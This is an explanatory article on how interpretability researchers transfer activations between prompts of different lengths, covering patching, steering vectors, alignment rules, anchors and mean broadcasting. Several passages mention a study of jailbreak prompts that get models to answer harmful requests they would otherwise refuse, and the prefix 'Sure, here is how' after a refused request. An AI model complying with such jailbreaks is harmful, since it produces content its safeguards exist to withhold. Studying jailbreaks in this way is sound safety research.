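# Transferring Activations Between Prompts of Different Lengths

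## What it means to move an activation from one prompt to another

Before a language model produces any text, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every piece of the prompt at every stage of the computation. These vectors are called activations, or internal states. Researchers who study how models work often take activations from a model's run on one prompt and put them into its run on another, either to find out what the activations contribute to the output or to change how the model behaves. This requires a rule for which vector goes where. The rule is obvious when the two prompts have the same length and structure, so papers rarely mention it. Otherwise, researchers have to choose a rule as part of the experiment.

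### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

A model works on tokens rather than words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list of common words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Small changes in the text can change the number of tokens. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps "weddings" with a space in front of it as one token but cuts "Weddings" into "W", "edd" and "ings". Two prompts with the same number of words can therefore have different numbers of tokens, and two prompts that match in length for one model can differ for another.

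The model gives each token a starting vector and passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads the running vectors and adds to them. For position $i$ and layer $l$, leaving out some normalization steps,

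$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}.$$

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another. It takes a weighted sum of vectors from several positions, with weights that the model computes from the vectors themselves. Unless the text says otherwise, "activation" and "state" both mean the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries.

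In these models, a causal mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so the state at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The state at "bank" can therefore contain information about "river" in "the river bank", but not in "the bank of the river". The word is the same in both prompts, but its states differ because the text before it differs.

Only the last token's state can draw on the complete prompt, which is one reason so many methods take their vectors from there. A change at position $i$ can affect only position $i$ and later ones. If two prompts begin with the same tokens, their states over that shared beginning are identical. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore leaves out the system text at the start of every chat prompt when comparing two prompts, since transferring those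 states would change nothing. Turner and colleagues' tokenizer puts the same special marker at the start of every prompt, so subtracting one prompt's states from another's always gives zero at that first position.

### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching means replacing activations in one run with activations from another and measuring how the output changes. Some papers call it an interchange intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines it by three runs. In the first, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. In the second, the model runs unchanged on "The Colosseum is in". In the third, the experimenter repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model answers "Paris"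 in the third run and not in the second, the chosen activation matters for producing that answer. Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is the source prompt, which supplies the activations, and the Colosseum prompt is the target prompt, whose run the experimenter changes.

The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares possible sources for the target prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where the model handles the landmark. "Il Colosseo è dentro" names the same landmark in Italian, so its activations help locate where the model keeps track of the language.

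Steering changes a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour, usually by adding a vector. The standard method derives this vector from a contrast pair, two prompts that differ in one property. In Activation Addition (ActAdd), introduced by Turner and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the second set of activations from the first, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the activations from a third prompt. When the third prompt was "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model steered with the love-minus-hate vector continued with a declaration of love.

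These additions can be large. For a vector made from "Anger" and "Calm", which worked well at a coefficient of 10, Turner and colleagues measured a change with nearly ten times the norm of the states it was added to. Where such a large vector is added probably matters.

### Why equal-length templates hide the problem

Most patching studies avoid the question of where to place an activation by building prompts whose token positions match. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, each pair matched in length under GPT-2's tokenizer. For their arithmetic experiments on GPT-J, they drew the numbers for addition and subtraction from 1 to 250 because the tokenizer splits large integers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) chose a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate stretch of reasoning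 text, partly because such text would have shifted the token positions so that they no longer matched between runs.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) defines a dataset as fully position-aligned if all its examples have the same number of tokens and each position has the same meaning throughout. For example, in a dataset of prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", position 2 is always the event and the last position is always the first two digits of the year to complete. The fifth state of one prompt then corresponds to the fifth state of any other, so matching them needs no further justification.

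Ordinary prompts usually differ in length and in what each position contains. Replacing "war" with "Black Plague" shifts every later token. Equal length isn't enough either, because the seventh tokens of two unrelated twelve-token sentences may play different roles. The problem is worst when researchers cannot write both prompts themselves. Kumar and Ahuja study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They want to patch from the plain request into the jailbreak, but a jailbreak can have any format and length as long as it succeeds. They describe naive token matching between the two as ill-specified.

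When two prompts cannot be lined up, one option is to do without the second prompt. Zhang and Nanda mention adding random noise to the important tokens as a fallback, though they prefer real prompts because the noise can push the model off-distribution, into states it would not produce on ordinary input. The other option is to keep both prompts and match them by some rule. The simplest rules use templates or labelled stretches of text, as with the event slot that both "war" and "Black Plague" fill.

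### A general form

All the methods for prompts of different lengths fit one formula. Fix a layer. Let the source prompt have $m$ tokens with states $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and the target prompt $n$ tokens with states $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The state that a method proposes for target position $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The alignment matrix $A$ has one row for each target token and one column for each source token. The weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of source state $j$ in the state placed at target position $i$. An experimenter who changes only some target positions needs only the rows for those positions.

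Because each row sums to 1, $r_i$ is a weighted average of source states. If all the source states were the same vector, every target position would receive that vector, whatever the weights. The rule does not fix the column sums, so one source token may supply many target positions while another supplies none. Some methods add conditions to prevent this.

For a template with $m = n$, the alignment matrix is the identity matrix, so $r_i = s_i$. If a method copies one chosen source state $j$ to target position $i$, row $i$ has a 1 in column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. More elaborate methods spread the weight over several columns.

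Once a method has produced $r_i$, an experimenter can use it in different ways:

- Replacement sets $t_i$ to $r_i$. This is ordinary patching.
- Blending moves $t_i$ part of the way, to $(1-\lambda)\,t_i + \lambda\, r_i$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
- Steering adds a multiple of a difference, giving $t_i + \alpha\, d_i$.

Steering and blending are the same operation when the difference is $d_i = r_i - t_i$ and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Steering methods usually use the difference between the activations of two source prompts instead, such as "Love" and "Hate".

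### Steering can meet the problem twice

With a contrast pair there are three prompts. The experimenter must first match the two prompts of the pair in order to subtract one from the other, and then match the resulting vectors to the target prompt. Write $p_j$ for the states of the positive prompt and $q_k$ for those of the negative one. The two steps are

$$d_j = p_j - \sum_k B_{jk}\, q_k, \qquad t_i \leftarrow t_i + \alpha \sum_j A_{ij}\, d_j,$$

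where $B$ aligns the pair with each other and $A$ aligns the differences with the target.

A mistake in $B$ adds an unwanted component to the vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that each state consists of a part that depends on the word plus, in the positive prompt only, a part $v$ that represents the property of interest. If the subtraction pairs a word with the same word, the word parts cancel and $v$ remains. If it pairs "film" with "was", the result is $v$ plus the difference between the word parts for "film" and "was", which has nothing to do with the property. Averaging over many pairs removes these differences only if they vary from pair to pair. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that positive and negative prompts often differ in ways such as length, syntax and answer format, and warns that the extracted direction may encode these differences rather than the intended concept.

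In ActAdd, Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt of the pair on the right, usually with spaces, until both have the same number of tokens, then subtract the activations position by position. The resulting sequence of vectors is usually shorter than the target prompt, so they must also choose where to start adding it. In their experiments, they always start at the front. They report that adding the vectors further along steers more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably breaks the output's syntax.

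Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a widely used successor, still involves both choices, even though it leaves no sequence to align. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises it, CAA takes the activation at the last token of each prompt, averages the positive-minus-negative differences over many pairs, and adds the resulting vector at every token position during generation. It therefore matches last token with last token and gives every generated position the same vector, so $A$ is a single column of ones.

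More recent work treats these choices as settings to report. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, use separate symbols for the positions where they extract and inject a vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares four models with different tokenizers and chat formats, and defines positions by their function. It extracts at the position that bears the answer and starts steering where the model's own answer begins, whatever the token count at that point.

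### A toy case

A very small example makes it possible to compare methods by hand. Let states have two entries instead of thousands. The source prompt has two tokens and the target prompt has three:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source states | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | none |
| Target states | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1) |

The first source state points in the same direction as the first target state and is twice as long. The same is true of the second source state and the third target state. The second target state points between these two directions, somewhat closer to the first, and has no obvious match among the source states.

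The alignment matrix here has three rows and two columns. Since each row sums to 1, a single number fixes a whole row. If $a_i$ is the weight that target position $i$ gives to the first source token, then

$$r_i = a_i\,(2,0) + (1-a_i)\,(0,2) = (2a_i,\ 2-2a_i).$$

Any method therefore amounts to a choice of three weights, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The entries of every transferred state add up to 2, while those of every target state add up to 1, so full replacement changes the scale of the target states whatever the weights.

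### What "corresponding" can mean

When we say a method should send each source state to the corresponding target position, "corresponding" can mean at least three things. Two tokens may have the same position, counted from the start, the end, or a landmark such as a line break. They may have the same meaning, as the same word or as words that fill the same slot in a sentence. Or their states may have the same causal role, meaning the model uses them in the same way to produce its output. All three usually coincide in a well-made template, but in other prompts two tokens can match in one way and not another.

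Position and meaning can vary independently even between prompts of equal length. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary", the second name mentioned. If the second sentence begins with "Mary" instead, the answer becomes "John", the first name mentioned, so both the identity and the position of the answer have changed. If the first sentence also begins with "Mary and John", the answer is still "John" but now comes second, as in the original. Patching from this last prompt can therefore trace which name is the answer but not its position.

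*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes a test in which a copied state could lead to three different answers. The target prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt rearranges the facts (Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea) and asks what Ann loves. The test copies the state at the last token of the source to the last token of the target. The model should then answer "jam" if the state encodes "the second person in the list", "ale" if it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

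All three outcomes occurred, in proportions that depended on the relevant item's position in the list. With lists of 20 items in the model Gemma-2-2B, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture across nine models. Moving the activation from the last token of one prompt to the last token of the other was an uncontroversial choice, but it did not settle what the activation would refer to in the new prompt.

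Steering vectors are ambiguous in a related way, since they can carry an answer's letter or its meaning. Gao and colleagues extracted CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. Under the original assignment, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. When A stood for "normal", B for "expected" and C for "taboo", steering still raised this score by 3.07 for the old letters but lowered it by 0.97 for the intended meanings, so the vectors had mostly carried the letter. On a dataset of judgments about everyday actions, the effect followed the meaning instead.

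Causal role is the hardest of the three to identify from a prompt because it can move from one token to another during the computation. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) patched activations between sentences that differed only in their subject, "linguist" or "actor". The patch worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

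In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that the shift also depends on the model. They asked models to complete rhyming couplets and patched in states from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where the line break began to influence the rhyme instead. At layer 33, patching the line break produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples, with a wide interval of 48% to 78% because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word kept its influence at every layer and the line break had almost none, even though a simple classifier could extract information about the coming rhyme from the line break. A table that matches tokens by causal role would therefore have to change with depth in Gemma-3-27B, and the table that suits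 its later layers would select the wrong token in the other two models.

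## Matching positions by rule

The simplest way to match two prompts is to fix the alignment matrix in advance, using only the text and the order of its tokens. The matrix takes almost no compute to build, and other researchers can reproduce it exactly. But it is usually the same at every layer, so it cannot track information that moves from one token to another partway through the model, as information about the coming rhyme did in Gemma-3-27B. The rules below differ mainly in how much structure the two prompts must share.

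### Keeping only pairs of equal length

The most cautious rule is to discard every pair whose lengths differ and match the rest position by position. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang et al., 2026) uses this rule to study how models treat drug names. Drug names have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for a class of antibiotics. To isolate the effect of the ending, the experimenters replaced parts of real names with invented ones. "Dimicillin" has an invented stem and a real ending, while "dimiglimto" is invented throughout. Patching activations from a prompt about dimicillin into an otherwise identical prompt about dimiglimto therefore restores the contribution of the ending alone.

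The tokenizer often splits real and invented drug names into different numbers of tokens. Mo and colleagues kept a set of four names (the real one, two half-invented ones and a fully invented one) only if all four names had the same number of tokens and all four full prompts did too. They also required the real name to raise the probability of the target answer by more than 0.1 compared with the fully invented name. They started with 653 drugs and ten invented variants of each, and ended with 168 sets covering 56 endings.

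They do not report how much of this loss came from length matching. The other filter probably caused much of it, since one of their models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, showed no reliable signal for 384 of the 653 drugs in a multiple-choice test.

Selecting names by length can also bias the sample. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split invented ones, so a real name with the same number of tokens as its invented variants is more likely to be rare. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo relied somewhat more on the ending when the drug was rare in its training data (a rank correlation of −0.21 between reliance and frequency). The filter could therefore favour drugs with a large effect. However, Mo and colleagues found no significant correlation between reliance and either of two measures of how the tokenizer split the name, so the bias is probably small in this case.

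The rule assumes that when token counts are equal, tokens at the same position play the same role. This assumption can fail for two drug names if the ending begins at the second token of one and the third token of the other. It fails more often for pairs of freely written prompts, and few such pairs pass the filter anyway.

In the drug study, the strongest effects appeared at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. For Meditron3, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B, the best patch at the last token of the name raised the probability of the target answer by 0.18, while the best patch at the first token raised it by less than 0.01. The last token of the name and the last token of the prompt are easy to find in a prompt of any length, so an experiment that patched only those two positions would not have needed the filter.

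### Transferring at one position

Many experimenters choose one token that they can identify in both prompts, usually the last token of a word or of the whole prompt, and copy only its state from one prompt to the other, so the prompts can have different lengths.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used this rule to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language that expresses it. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing five translated words and a sixth word to translate. In one pairing, the source prompt was for German-to-Italian translation and the target prompt for French-to-Chinese, with a different word to translate in each, such as "book" in the source and "lemon" in the target. Because words differ in their number of tokens, they copied the state at the last token of the source word to the last token of the target word,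 at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "book", which showed that the patch had changed the concept but not the output language.

Copying the state at the last token of the whole prompt, one layer at a time, gave different results. Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From about layer 12 to layer 16 it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and after that "libro", the Italian for "book", so no layer gave "book" in Chinese. Both this choice and the earlier one match last token with last token, but only the earlier one changed the concept without changing the language.

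A single well-defined position also makes it easy to combine several source prompts. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages and patched in the average. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up, and they found the same improvement in the other models they tested.

The rule assumes that the information of interest has collected at the chosen token and that later positions read it from there. This is plausible for a single word but less so for an argument or a story. If the target word has several tokens, the earlier ones keep their old states, which later positions can still read.

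A copied state can also carry information that the experimenter did not intend to transfer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) copies the state at the last token of a subject's name between prompts that ask about the same subject and differ only in a date. In all four models, this raised the score of the answer that was true at the source prompt's date and lowered the score of the answer that was true at the target prompt's date. The name was the same in both prompts, but its state already contained information about the date.

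Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) applied the rule to two runs of very different lengths in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. In the source run, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. In the target run, it got the same question but was told to give only the final number. They copied the state of each reasoning token, one at a time, to the last token of the target prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this at every other layer for 1,319 school arithmetic problems.

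| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems solved by at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of single patches, worst to best layer | 18.2–32.7% | 24.4–35.3% |

The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any one of its patches works, so it is less impressive than it looks. A reasoning text of 150 tokens, patched at 16 layers, gives 2,400 attempts. As a control on 100 problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind about 65,000 successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer. This shows that the content of the state matters for most successful patches, but not how many problems random vectors would solve given thousands of attempts at each.

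It is also unclear what the successful patches transferred. The patched model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction to answer directly. For Llama, 62.5% of patches that produced a full written solution led to the right answer, compared with 10.8% of those that produced only a number. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than states from the last quarter (33.6% versus 22.0%). When the model had enough room to write, it solved up to 80% of the problems with the best single combination of token position and layer from the first quarter. Since the model had done little of the arithmetic by that point in the reasoning, some of these patches probably transferred a tendency to reason step by step rather than a solution.

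Mehrafarin and colleagues chose the last target token after a preliminary test on 64 problems, in which they patched every source position into every target position. Patches into the last target position had the strongest effect, measured by how much they lowered the probability of the model's original answer. But a position where patches are disruptive is not necessarily the best place to receive useful information. On the source side, the researchers tried every token instead of choosing one, a search that some attention-based methods replace with a trained network.

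### Lining up from the front

An experimenter can transfer a sequence of states by matching the first token of one prompt with the first token of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Activation Addition padded the shorter prompt of its contrast pair on the right, then matched positions this way both between the two prompts and when adding the result to the target prompt.

Because of the causal mask, padding on the right cannot affect the states of the real tokens before it. Padding on the left would line up the ends of the two prompts instead of the beginnings, but every real token could then attend to the padding, which might change that token's state. Even with padding on the right, a space added after "Love" can attend to "Love", so the space's state contains some information about the word, and the subtraction includes that information too.

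How well the rule works depends on where the two prompts diverge. Take "The film was good" and "The film was not at all good", and suppose that each word is one token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt | The | film | was | good | (space) | (space) | (space) |
| Negative prompt | The | film | was | not | at | all | good |

The first three differences are exactly zero because the prompts are identical up to that point. The fourth is the state for "good" minus the state for "not", and the last is the state for a space minus the state for "good". A vector meant to capture a favourable opinion therefore consists largely of differences between unrelated words. Lining up the prompts from the end would match "good" with "good", but also "was" with "all" and "film" with "at". Pairs of single words, such as "Love" and "Hate", are much less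 prone to this kind of error.

The second step, adding the vectors to the target, arguably does not require corresponding tokens. Addition preserves what the model had already computed at a position, and later positions can read the added vector through attention, whichever token it was added to. This would explain how a vector made from "Love" and "Hate" could change the continuation of "I hate you because" even though it was added at the front of the sentence.

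The argument does not apply to patching by replacement, which removes the target's state, or to a mismatch within the contrast pair, which distorts the vector.

Replacement from the front mismatches states even in the toy case with two source tokens and three target tokens. The first source state, (2, 0), goes to the first target position, which is a good match. The second, (0, 2), replaces the second target state, (0.6, 0.4), although it points in the same direction as the third target state, (0, 1), which is not replaced.

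The front of a prompt may also be a poor place to intervene. Many chat prompts begin with system text, so a short sequence of vectors would affect only that text and not the user's request. A sequence as long as the target prompt reaches the last token, where Turner and colleagues found that additions break the output's syntax.

### Comparing only at shared tokens

Two prompts of different lengths may share some text. An experimenter can also append the same answer to both, such as "Yes, that is fine" after two different questions. Each token of the answer then matches the same token in the other run, and the experimenter compares or transfers activations only at those positions.

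Shared text is useful only after the point where the prompts diverge, because the states over a shared beginning are identical. Over a shared ending, the states can differ even though the words are the same. Subtracting them cancels the parts that depend on the word and leaves mostly the effect of the earlier text.

The cancellation is not perfect. GPT-2, for example, adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so the same answer has different input vectors after a short prompt than after a long one.

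Chat prompts usually share an ending already, because fixed tokens mark the change from the user's turn to the model's. The prompts that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used to study choices between short-term and long-term rewards have four such tokens: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". At layer 31, the states for the two kinds of choice overlapped heavily at the first of these tokens and were clearly separate by the fourth. This observation comes from looking at two-dimensional plots rather than from a statistical test, but it suggests that the result can depend on which shared token the experimenter picks, even when there are only four.

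Another experiment in the same study shows that a shared token may contain only a faint trace of the property. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used prompts in which the user's text already included the chosen option. They first took states at the line break after "assistant", which is the same in every prompt. When they switched to the last token of the option, the accuracy of a simple classifier rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the norm of the steering vector rose from 2.62 to 30.30.

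They call the earlier vector "essentially normalized noise", which seems too strong, since a classifier was right 93% of the time at that position. The larger norm is also hard to interpret because the last word of the option varies from prompt to prompt. Some of the increase may come from differences between these words, which would not arise at the shared line break.

The rule fails when no natural text fits both prompts. A researcher could add "Sure, here is how" after a request that the model would always refuse, but the resulting states might be off-distribution. The rule also doesn't match the tokens before the shared text, so a researcher cannot use it to find where in the prompt the difference arose.

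### Labelling stretches of text by role

When prompts share more structure, a rule can match positions across the whole of each prompt. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans of consecutive tokens, with each label marking the same role in every prompt. They use these spans to find circuits, small parts of a model's computation that account for its behaviour on a task.

Their circuits consist of edges. An edge links the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. Patching every edge separately would take too long, since GPT-2 small has about 590,000 of them on an average prompt in one of the tasks. A standard approximation instead estimates the effect of patching the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

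$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the target prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on the source prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive the task score $M$ is to the input of $v$. Haklay and colleagues extend this method so that it gives each edge a separate score at each position and includes the edges through which attention carries information between positions. They call the result position-aware edge attribution patching, or PEAP.

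Earlier automatic methods commonly added up an edge's scores over all positions, which needs no alignment but loses information. An edge that scores +5 at one token and −4 at another totals 1 and looks unimportant. To see how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They ranked the edges of GPT-2 small once by the sum of absolute scores, which cannot cancel, and once by adding the signed scores across positions first. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by a single method on different subsets of the data.

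Summing scores also favours edges with a small effect at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. The difference between summing absolute scores over positions and taking the largest was 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

Keeping positions separate requires some way to combine prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues do this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover every token. The schema for the sentence above has a span for each name, one for "to the store," and one for "gave a drink", among others. An edge between two spans $s_1$ and $s_2$ then stands for all the edges of the same kind that run from a token in $s_1$ to a token in $s_2$:

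$$f_x(e) = \{(u_i, v_j) : i \in s_1,\ j \in s_2\}.$$

Its score is the sum of those token-level scores, averaged over the prompts $x$ in the dataset $D$:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e').$$

Suppose that "war" is one token and has a score of 0.4 on some edge to the last token of the prompt. In another prompt, "Black" and "Plague" fill the same span and score 0.3 and 0.2 on the corresponding edges. The span-level score is 0.4 in the first prompt and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 in the second, so the average is 0.45. To test a finished circuit on a prompt, the experimenter translates each span-level edge in the circuit back into all its token-level edges in that prompt, and uses replacement values for every edge outside the circuit.

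Haklay and colleagues judged circuits mainly by how often the circuit alone predicted the same next token as the full model. They tested GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in total. Circuits that distinguished positions could be much smaller than circuits that did not and still match the full model well. On the year-completion task, the circuits that distinguished positions achieved similar results with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

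Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote schemas that worked about as well as human-written ones when it was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study. Claude was less reliable at applying a schema to each prompt. In one setting, it validly divided 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% of prompts in three runs of the procedure, and the main experiments used the best run.

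Where the span boundaries fall also matters. In the year task, Claude's schema without the extra information put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the human schema split them into two pairs. Small circuits matched the full model less well with the four-digit span, but large ones matched it better. One possible reason is that the formula adds signed scores within a span, so positive and negative scores can cancel inside a long span, even though PEAP avoids this cancellation across the prompt.

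The rule assumes that every prompt contains the same roles in the same order, although a span may be empty. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" have the same roles, but the first two names are swapped. Because of the causal mask, an edge from Mary's span to John's exists only in the first prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore treated the two forms as separate datasets. A single span containing both names would have covered both forms but mixed the signals from the two names.

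A schema is also an incomplete transfer rule, because it combines scores from different prompts rather than moving states between them. To patch "Black Plague" into "war", an experimenter would still have to choose the state for "Black", the state for "Plague" or a mixture of the two. In the alignment matrix, the schema determines which blocks may contain weight, but not the weights inside each block.

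### Interpolating between landmarks

One way to fill in those blocks is to stretch or compress each part of the source prompt to fit the corresponding part of the target. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do this for prompts with a fixed layout, in which different rewards and time limits take up different numbers of tokens. Their landmarks, or anchors, are section headings such as CONSTRAINT and ACTION, the option labels, the reward amounts, the time values, and the two ends of the prompt. Between neighbouring anchors $a$ and $b$, source position $p$ goes to target position

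$$p' = a_{\text{tgt}} + \frac{p - a_{\text{src}}}{b_{\text{src}} - a_{\text{src}}}\,(b_{\text{tgt}} - a_{\text{tgt}}).$$

The rule matches a token 40% of the way from one anchor to the next with the point 40% of the way between the same anchors in the other prompt.

Suppose that one section of the source is "Results count after 1 year" and the same section of the target is "Results count after 2 years and 6 months". Let each word or number be one token, and count from 0 at "Results". The next heading is then at position 5 in the source and position 8 in the target. If "Results" and the next heading are the only anchors, every source position is multiplied by 8/5. An extra anchor at the start of the time value, which is position 3 in both prompts, improves the match:

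| Source token | Position | Target without the time anchor | Target with the time anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0 | 0, "Results" | 0, "Results" |
| count | 1 | 1.6, nearest "after" | 1, "count" |
| after | 2 | 3.2, nearest "2" | 2, "after" |
| 1 | 3 | 4.8, nearest "and" | 3, "2" |
| year | 4 | 6.4, nearest "6" | 5.5, between "and" and "6" |

Without the extra anchor, the method maps the number 1 to the word "and". Adding the anchor matches the numbers correctly, but "year" still doesn't map to "years". The method assumes that text between anchors stretches evenly, which is least true where one prompt has words with no counterpart in the other.

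Five source states also cannot fill eight target positions, so at least three positions keep their old states. With eight source states and five target positions, some states would map to the same position. To fill every target position, an experimenter can run the formula backwards, starting from each target token and finding the point in the source that its state should come from.

For the residual stream, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patch only the last token before the model's choice, and remark that patching all positions would be uninformative. Later layers receive information about the prompt only through the residual stream, so if the two prompts have the same length and an experimenter replaces the residual stream at every position, those layers compute exactly what they would have computed for the source prompt. The model then gives the source prompt's answer whichever layer the experimenter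 picks, so the test cannot distinguish one layer from another.

The problem does not arise when patching the output of a single attention or feed-forward part, because the rest of the residual stream stays in place. In a separate experiment with prompts of exactly 34 tokens, the same researchers patched such outputs at all positions at once.

When the prompts differ in length, replacing the whole residual stream no longer reproduces the source run exactly, because some states are missing or duplicated and the number of positions available to attention has changed. The patched model may fail to give the source's answer simply because the positions were poorly aligned. An experimenter who sees a weak effect has to rule this out before drawing conclusions about the layer.

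If two prompts have no headings or other landmarks in common, the only anchors left are the first and last tokens. Interpolation then becomes resampling by index, the same idea as stretching a short recording to fit a longer one. For $m$ source tokens and $n$ target tokens, counting from 1, target position $i$ takes its state from source position

$$1 + (i-1)\,\frac{m-1}{n-1}.$$

When the calculated source position falls between two tokens, the experimenter can use the nearer token's state or blend the two states, giving more weight to the nearer one. In the toy case, the three target positions correspond to source positions 1, 1.5 and 2. With blending, the weights on the first source token are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the transferred states are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The transferred states now match the target's in direction at both ends, which lining up the prompts from the front did not achieve.

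Resampling works for any two prompts of at least two tokens each, and Kumar and Ahuja use a form of it for jailbreaks. It assumes that tokens the same fraction of the way through each prompt play the same role, which can easily fail for long prompts. Suppose a plain request has 12 tokens and a jailbreak has 300, with a long story first and the request in the last 20. Resampling spreads the plain request's 12 states evenly over the jailbreak. Most of them end up in the story, and the 20 tokens that contain the request receive only blends of the last two states.

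## Mean broadcasting: one averaged vector at every position

Mean broadcasting avoids matching tokens altogether. The experimenter averages the source states and uses the result at every target position, so every entry of the alignment matrix is $1/m$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The formula does not depend on the number of target tokens, so the method works for any two prompts. With the 12-token request and the 300-token jailbreak, every token of the jailbreak gets the same vector, so the method cannot transfer the wrong part of the request into the story.

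In the toy case, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), and all three target positions receive it. This vector is a good match for the second target state, (0.6, 0.4), which points in almost the same direction. The first and third target states each point in exactly the same direction as one of the source states, but they receive a vector 45 degrees away from that direction.

The average also has a smaller norm than the source states. Both source states have norm 2, but their average, (1, 1), has norm 1.41, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. For $m$ orthogonal states of equal norm, the average's norm is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. Real states usually have a large component in common, so averaging shrinks the norm less, though one state with an unusually large norm, often the first token's, can dominate the average.

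### Three kinds of average

Papers use "mean activation" for three different calculations. Suppose there are $N$ prompts, and let $h_{k,j}$ be the state at token $j$ of prompt $k$, which has $m_k$ tokens.

| Average over | Formula | Differences it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens of one prompt | $\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_j h_{k,j}$ | Between tokens |
| Many prompts at one position, such as the last | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k h_{k,m_k}$ | Between prompts |
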